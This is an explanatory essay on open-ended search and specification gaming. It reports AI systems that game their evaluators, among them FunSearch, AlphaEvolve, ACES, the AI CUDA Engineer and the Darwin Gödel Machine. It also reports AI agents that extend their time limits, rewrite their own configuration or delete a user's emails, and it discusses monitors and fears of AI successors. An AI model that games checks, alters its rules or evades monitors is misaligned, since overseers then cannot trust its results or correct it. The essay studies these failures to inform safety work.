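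Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television to show why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. A screen of random static isn't open-ended because it soon stops being novel. The observer learns that every pattern is equally likely and can't predict any better than that. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because although each change may be new, the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

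Ronald and colleagues' emergence test required surprise to last. Hughes and colleagues expect each surprise to fade as the observer learns, but require harder ones to keep coming. They quote the researcher Lisa Soros's remark that people will be surprised "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

The verdict can depend on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from a series of aircraft designs, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. It can also depend on what the observer tries to predict, and Hughes and colleagues treat this choice as the definition of what is interesting. Someone trying to predict exactly where each robot outside Lehman and Stanley's maze would come to rest might be surprised for a long time, while someone interested in whether the robots could get around walls would soon have nothing left to learn.

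The definition doesn't require anybody to want the artefacts. A system that kept finding new loopholes, each obvious once someone had explained it, could count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues do say that, for safety, human observers must take priority over other observers. An AI system with a better memory might keep finding its own work learnable after people could no longer follow it.

### Three levels of incentive

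In 2018, Lehman and Clune described evolved exploits as examples of creativity. Two years later, they and Ecoffet, a colleague at Uber's AI laboratory, considered what could go wrong when evolution has no fixed objective. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels of incentive. The maze column below applies these levels to novelty search.

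| Level | Meaning | Maze experiment | Biological evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the experimenter really wants, including safety | A robot that can reach the goal | Beneficial general intelligence, for the sake of argument |
| Explicit incentives | What the search rewards | Stopping somewhere new | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the evolved agents themselves pursue | None, because the robots don't learn | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives |

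A gap between the first two levels is the familiar problem of a misspecified measure. Ecoffet and colleagues expect this problem to be harder to control in open-ended search, because the explicit incentive is often only a guess about what will lead to good results. For example, rewarding survival in the hope of producing intelligence is much less direct than rewarding correct answers.

The gap between the second and third levels can appear only if the evolved agents learn or pursue goals of their own. Ackley and Littman's simulated agents did this in a simple way, by learning to improve the ratings. Humans are the best-known example. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Sexual desire led our ancestors to reproduce, but birth control now lets people satisfy it without having children.

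AI safety researchers usually treat gaps like these as dangerous. They worry, for example, that a very capable system could pursue a trivial goal so far that it turns everything into paperclips. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that humans have often benefited from departing from evolution's "goal". People can reason about their desires and decide to pursue justice, art or knowledge. A society that cared only about maximising reproduction would get rid of most of these as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth comes from "transcending" the incentive that produced us, and it might even be desirable for artificial agents to do the same.

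This is a good reason not to assume that every divergence is harmful, but it gives little reason to expect divergence to benefit the person running the search. Nobody was running biological evolution, so nobody lost anything when people began using contraception. If an experimenter had bred humans to produce as many children as possible, contraception would have been an exploit, because people would be satisfying their evolved desires without serving the experimenter's purpose. The experimenter would also regard art and justice as side effects.

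The argument also relies on human values to judge humans. We approve of what we came to care about, and agents that came to care about something else might approve of that just as sincerely. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty when they ask whether evolved agents would respect the moral worth of humans. They suggest studying how human morality evolved and whether it was likely to. They add that if moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, agents that can reason might be more likely to discover them.

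### Creativity and control

In the same paper, Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether anyone can control an open-ended search without ruining it. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help people make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and who they may tell, and progress probably slows down. It isn't obvious how to get most of the first society's inventions while keeping most of the second's safety.

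People can sometimes shape the products of evolution afterwards, as they did when they bred wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to solve one problem caused ecological havoc without solving it.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations but propose some experiments. Researchers could stop an open-ended search partway, continue it in many separate copies and see how far the copies diverge. They could use novelty search to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. They could also imitate the move from simulation to reality by evolving agents in a rough simulator and testing them in a more accurate one. That last test might have caught some of the creatures that drew energy from calculation errors in Sims's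 simulator.

### The case for safety first

By the mid-2020s researchers were combining open-ended methods with language models, which can propose variations and judge which look interesting. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argued in *Position* that researchers should address the risks of such systems before deploying them widely. They used Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness to conclude that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. If there will always be a later artefact that is harder to predict, then passing a safety test today doesn't guarantee that everything the system goes on to produce will be safe.

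The definition supports this conclusion only for an observer who stops watching, because learnability means that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting. The definition also doesn't cover harm, since a surprising artefact may be safe. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about alignment need a separate assumption about human values.

They also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some basis for prediction. The history of evolved exploits suggests that this contrast overstates how much a fixed reward helps. Krcah knew that creatures with high scores would win, but not that they would do somersaults.

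Their argument is stronger on the problem of judging what is interesting. Because novelty alone rewards trivial differences, developers use models that approximate human judgements of what is new and worthwhile. Sheth and colleagues warn that these models are proxies too, and that a system may satisfy them with results that are misleading or repetitive. They make four main groups of proposals:

- Oversight would continue while the system runs. Cheap monitors would check every output and pass worrying ones to more capable monitors or to people.
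- Constraints could keep exploration close to behaviours known to be safe, limit how much each artefact differs from the last, and rule out some actions entirely.
- Adaptive alignment would update the system's safety training as its abilities and surroundings change.
- Continuous evaluation would use tests that change along with the system, including deliberate attempts to make it fail.

Continuous oversight answers the objection about observers who stop watching, but it could fail as Ofria's tests did if systems evolve to behave differently when an overseer checks them. Sheth and colleagues suggest letting the overseers evolve too. This might help, but nobody can be sure the overseers would keep up.

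Tight control may limit the creativity that makes open-ended AI valuable, according to *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), ELLIS Institute Tübingen's summary of the paper. Sheth and colleagues go further and claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They don't prove this or test it experimentally, and a better simulator, for instance, might make a search both safer and more productive. Their more modest practical advice would allow freer exploration in art and games than in medicine or robotics.

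Sheth and colleagues take their examples of actual harm from OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. According to reports they cite, one OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask for confirmation. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and the change went unnoticed for two weeks. The second case is closer to their concern, because the agent was altering the rules that guided its later behaviour. In the first, an agent doing an ordinary task lost a restriction, which can happen without any search for novelty. Sheth and colleagues call these cases precursors and say that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use.

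## When did the same cases come to be read as warnings about AI?

Artificial life researchers were discussing the dangers of their work by 1990. They feared that digital organisms might escape onto other people's computers, or that artificial life might one day compete with humanity, which are different dangers from the ones Sheth and colleagues describe. Between 2014 and 2019, writers on AI safety began using the evolved exploits as small examples of what a far more capable system might do with a badly stated goal.

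### Escape and competition

Ray ran Tierra on a virtual computer partly for safety, which he called his most urgent reason. Programs that evolved in the code of a real machine might turn into viruses or worms, which Ray thought could be difficult to eradicate because their code would keep changing. Tierra's creatures were only data to a real computer, so he considered them no more of a threat than a word-processor file.

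The viruses of the time could copy themselves but not evolve, because almost any mutation would have broken them. Ray thought this was fortunate. Yet he quoted the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin, who thought making self-copying programs robust enough to evolve was probably the central problem of artificial life. Researchers in the field were working to remove the weakness that kept viruses from evolving, so they needed another barrier.

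Farmer and Belin (1990) wrote about the dangers at more length in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*. They prepared the essay for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and Langton and his co-editors included it in a 1991 volume. In the autumn of 1988, a self-copying program had spread across a network built by the US defence department and halted computers at many universities and national laboratories. Farmer and Belin expected that somebody would eventually create a virus that could evolve far beyond its original form. They added that all responsible artificial life researchers confined their organisms to specialised environments.

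Farmer and Belin's longer-term concern was that humans might become "the first species to create its own successor". They predicted that artificial organisms would appear within 50 to 100 years, and that economic and political pressure would make them more sophisticated until they equalled or surpassed people. The organisms might learn to redesign themselves, since their genes would be computer files, and evolution would then speed up enormously. These successors might be "cold and malevolent", or they might be wiser than us, and the essay calls shunning artificial life without deeper thought "shallow anthropocentrism".

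Farmer and Belin called one military scenario particularly frightening, in which self-reproducing war machines, once they existed, might be impossible to dismantle even if everyone agreed to try. Farmer and Belin hoped for treaties to prevent this, and for peaceful uses of the technology instead.

They came closest to the problem of badly stated goals when they remarked that people would, at least at the outset, shape the "innate drives" of artificial organisms. But a war machine is dangerous because somebody wanted a weapon, whereas GenProg's empty list resulted from a careless test in a project with a harmless purpose. A treaty against weapons would do nothing about a machine built for peaceful use but given a carelessly written objective.

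Other researchers warned about careless objectives. Sims expected evolving creatures to find any bug that leaked energy, and Schoenauer and Sebag urged engineers to examine their fitness functions before a run. But they were worried about wasted effort and worthless results, not harm to anyone outside the laboratory.

### From curiosity to warning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the two concerns together in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines became much more intelligent than people. He used Thompson's tone detector and the evolved radio in a discussion of "tool AI". Some people had suggested that AI would be safer as a tool, like software that plans a route, than as an agent that pursues its own goals. Bostrom replied that a powerful tool would still have to search for solutions that met some formal criterion, and might return one that met it in a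 disastrous way. An online reading group's discussion of the chapter, *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, summarises his argument as the claim that a strong enough search process "is more or less a goal".

The two circuits showed that even a simple, blind search could meet a criterion in a way nobody had intended. Bostrom extrapolated this to a search guided by superhuman intelligence. Bird and Layzell had valued the radio because evolution had built a new sensor, while Bostrom thought the important fact was that nobody had asked for one.

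Readers could still see the circuits as marvels. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, lists Bostrom's two circuits among designs that humans could never have conceived. The writer found this fascinating, but expected such designs to make much of technology impossible for people to understand. (The post mistakenly calls the oscillator an "oscilloscope", the instrument that Layzell used to examine it.) How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* also mentions Bostrom, but tells the radio's story as detective work with a baffling twist.

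In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, about accidents in machine learning systems that engineers were already building or soon would be. They cited the radio as an early case of reward hacking, alongside examples from other fields. They argued that a problem found in so many areas was probably general, and that it would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Bostrom had used the circuits to think about superintelligence, but Amodei and colleagues wanted machine learning researchers to start studying the problem with ordinary experiments.

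A collection of anecdotes about digital evolution first circulated in March 2018. In April, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, published a list of specification gaming examples that drew on it. Her table put evolved creatures alongside game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards. There, Sims's falling creatures appeared as one instance of a failure that also occurred in systems that did not use evolution, rather than as part of the history of artificial life.

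The anecdote collection itself connects its misspecified fitness functions to AI safety in a short passage near the end. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to adopt an "adversarial mindset" and look for ways a candidate could exploit an innocent-looking design decision, above all where safety is at stake. They also suggest that digital evolution could be good training, because experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what an incentive will produce, though the first results in a new simulation sometimes still make them laugh.

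A year later, Lehman (2019) developed the connection on his own in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*. He explained how each of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had defined could arise in evolution. He used their example of an office-cleaning robot but assumed that its controller had evolved.

| Problem | What could go wrong with the cleaning robot |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It reaches its destination but knocks over an expensive vase on the way |
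| Reward hacking | It earns a reward for every mess it cleans, so it makes new messes |
| Scalable oversight | A person has time only for a quick look at the room, so it hides dirt under a rug |
| Safe exploration | It has to break a vase during training to learn that breaking vases is bad |
| Distributional shift | It meets a situation unlike any in its training and behaves inappropriately |

Lehman's main contribution was to explain why evolutionary researchers had seen so little harm. They usually built closed worlds containing only what the task required. A simulated robot in a maze of bare walls has no vase to break. If it exploits the fitness function, the experimenter loses some time, changes the function and tries again. Lehman pointed out that this trial and error would be dangerous with a robot evolving among people, because even the early, faulty fitness functions would have to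 avoid causing harm.

He also thought evolution might be useful for safety, because it can produce many different solutions and so might help engineers find rare failures before they release a product. Other researchers had already evolved images that made a vision system confidently give the wrong answer, and had used novelty search to look for hidden behaviour in the controller for a car's door locks. But he was unsure whether safety research designed for systems with explicit objectives would apply to open-ended evolution.

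### From toy simulators to capable AI

The extrapolation begins with an optimiser's tendency to find gaps between a measure and its purpose. A stronger optimiser can find gaps that a weaker one would miss, and its exploits can do more damage if people give it control over more of the world.

One objection is that falling creatures and twitching swimmers are poor evidence about systems that can read, plan and discuss what their users want. The creatures did not know that Sims wanted them to walk. Their simulators were home-made and full of faults, and Sims could correct a fault and start again. A system that understood the purpose of its task might avoid these mistakes.

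Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to answer this objection in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection. Lehman, Krakovna and Jeff Clune are among the co-authors. Most of the paper's 26 anecdotes are about reinforcement learning and language models, and 16 had not been published before.

One of the stories supports the claim that stronger search finds more exploits. In one task in NetHack, a computer game about exploring a dungeon, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues rewarded an agent for exploring, using a language model to judge what looked like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time on the task, which had defeated many earlier methods, but the researchers found that it never left the first level. Instead, it searched for a yellow mould and ate it, which made it hallucinate. Every monster then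 changed its appearance at random, and when a neighbouring monster looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. Earlier agents had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

Another story suggests that skill can keep an agent from using an exploit. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players make tools from materials they collect. A player could click on a recipe and quickly close the menu to make an item appear without crafting it. The item was useless, but the agent was still rewarded for it. An agent that had first learned from a wide range of human play used this trick and failed to progress. Another had first learned only from the opening minutes of games, when people repeatedly craft basic tools, and it avoided the trick. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can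 regularly earn the larger rewards that real tools make possible, it has little reason to use the fake ones.

These two cases suggest, as Layzell's oscillators and radios do, that a better search may settle on either the exploit or the intended solution, depending on which scores higher. Neither case shows that exploits become more frequent overall as systems improve, which the extrapolation requires, and a collection of anecdotes can't measure that trend.

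There is more direct evidence that exploits can carry over from simulation to real machines. In work published in 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. The network astonished the physicists by keeping the plasma stable, but it did so partly with coils intended for another purpose, which put a great deal of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again, for fear it would break the reactor. The team took those coils out of the network's control and retrained it. Martin Riedmiller, who led the research, described the network's use of everything available to it as "really cool". The objective left out something an engineer would know, that the reactor shouldn't be strained, just as the specification for the evolved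 lens left out a limit on thickness.

Dharna and colleagues' answer about understanding is less complete. They say people might once have blamed exploits on "brittle" AI that lacked context, but argue that language models have some common sense and still exploit their objectives. NetHack is not a good test of this, because the language model only helped design the reward, and the agent that ate the mould had no grasp of language. A better example is The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and two universities, in which a language model writes and runs its own experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the model tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. It had the general knowledge that Sims's creatures lacked, but still tried the shortcut. The system's developers found such attempts easy to spot and fix.

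Retelling the old cases as warnings can also distort them. Dharna and colleagues tell the story of the evolved radio and conclude that anything able to influence an optimiser's score, including people, can become part of its environment. But they describe the radio as what the experiment produced and leave out the half of Layzell's runs that produced real oscillators, so a reader would think that none of the runs had produced what was intended.

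The toy cases also provide no evidence that a capable system would want to deceive anyone, because a creature that topples over has no such wish. Bostrom's argument about tools avoids this difficulty because it depends only on what a search can find.

### Evolution with a language model

Since about 2023, researchers have tested the extrapolation quite literally, by putting language models inside evolutionary algorithms. GenProg edited programs more or less at random, whereas in the newer systems a language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes new versions. An evaluator, usually code supplied by the user, runs and scores each version. The changes are far more sensible than random ones, but the evaluator's scores still determine which survive.

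Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early success. Its best-known result concerned the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can choose in a high-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound, the size known to be achievable. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models they used were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the subject.

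Novikov also listed exploits that the team had seen. Some programs altered their own inputs, and others returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones. In one case FunSearch found where the computer's memory held the correct answer that the evaluator compared results against, and changed it to something easier to match. The GenProg variant that deleted its answer files had done much the same.

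FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve whole files of code. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. In most of their experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for a mathematical object, such as a good arrangement of points. Each program had a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and was scored on the best object it found. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and improved on it in several.

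They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. One weakness was that the evaluator sometimes checked a condition only at separate points when it should have held everywhere. A simple example, which is not theirs, shows the danger. Suppose that a function must never be negative, and that the evaluator checks it at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function

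f(x) = −sin²(100πx)

equals zero at every one of those points, so it passes. Between them, it is always negative. A finer grid would catch this function, but not a similar one with faster waves. Other exploits took advantage of unreliable answers from cheap language models that formed part of the set-up.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that evaluators need careful design. This is hard because a score that helps the search often has to reward things that nobody ultimately wants. They found that evolution often works better with a score that changes smoothly. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, they scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting how many touched. Thompson and Layzell had also needed gradual scores, and Layzell's rewarded his radios.

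A language model used as an evaluator can be misled by false claims in the text it evaluates. A system called ACES evolves programming puzzles to build a varied collection. One language model writes the puzzles, and another labels the skills that each requires. In an experiment that started with three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described its code as requiring advanced skills. The second model's labels reflected these comments, so the collection appeared diverse although much of the code was simple and irrelevant. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. In other systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that rewrites its own code, some variants have raised their scores by interfering with a check instead of correcting the fault it was meant to detect.

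In all these cases, the developers caught the exploit themselves, but Sakana AI missed one in its AI CUDA Engineer. This system evolves kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. It scored each kernel on speed, provided that the kernel's output matched that of a standard version. In February 2025 the company announced that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones. Within days, engineers elsewhere ran the published code and found that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than the standard version. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct output. The company apologised and said it would revise its results.

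Researchers have since begun to report such failures alongside their results. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two. A language model stores intermediate results from the text it has processed, and the researchers were evolving rules for which entries to discard when space is short. Their evaluator didn't check whether programs kept more entries than allowed, so a change that did nothing useful could pass. They added the check, corrected the evolved programs and reran the tests. Later, in a long run, they found that the program from round 1,264 relied on a change to code that was supposed to be locked. They discarded it and reported the program from round 1,073 instead. Because they had only one such run, they could not tell whether its success was more than luck.

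The same paper notes that the standard prompt never told the language model which parts of the code were off limits. The model may therefore have had no information about the rule it broke, although people often describe changes like this as cheating. It could not have inferred the rule from general knowledge, because the researchers had chosen the limits themselves.

| System | What earned a high score | What went wrong | Who noticed | Announced as a success first? |
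|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Output that matched a stored answer | A program changed the stored answer | Its developers | No |
| AlphaEvolve | A better mathematical object | The evaluator checked some conditions only approximately | The mathematicians using it | No |
| ACES | Puzzles that needed many different skills | Comments misled the model that labelled them | Its developers | No |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Fast kernels with correct output | Some kernels avoided the check for correctness | Outside engineers | Yes |
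| Cache rules | Good performance with limited storage | The evaluator didn't check the limit, and a program changed locked code | The researchers | No |

The table probably makes developers look more vigilant than they are, since it can't include exploits that nobody has noticed. The AI CUDA Engineer's exploit came to light because Sakana AI had published the code and outsiders could time it themselves.

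A language model that usually writes honest code does not solve the problem, because selection can multiply a rare exploit very quickly. Suppose, as an illustration, that 99 honest programs score 1 each and one exploit scores 100. If programs reproduce in proportion to their scores, the exploit can expect

100 / (99 + 100) ≈ 50%

of the offspring. If they all inherit the trick, about half of the next generation will have it, and their share of the generation after that will be

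(50 × 100) / (50 × 100 + 50 × 1) ≈ 99%

Feldt's brake exploit had taken over its population in the 1990s.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can make the rest of a search meaningless. Its system, Vesper, has a separate AI agent read the code of every program that passes evaluation. If the agent decides that a program exploits the evaluator instead of solving the problem, the program can't become a parent. This could stop an exploit before it spreads, if the agent recognises it. But evolution now also favours any program that gets past the agent. The labelling model in ACES also read code, and the comments misled it.
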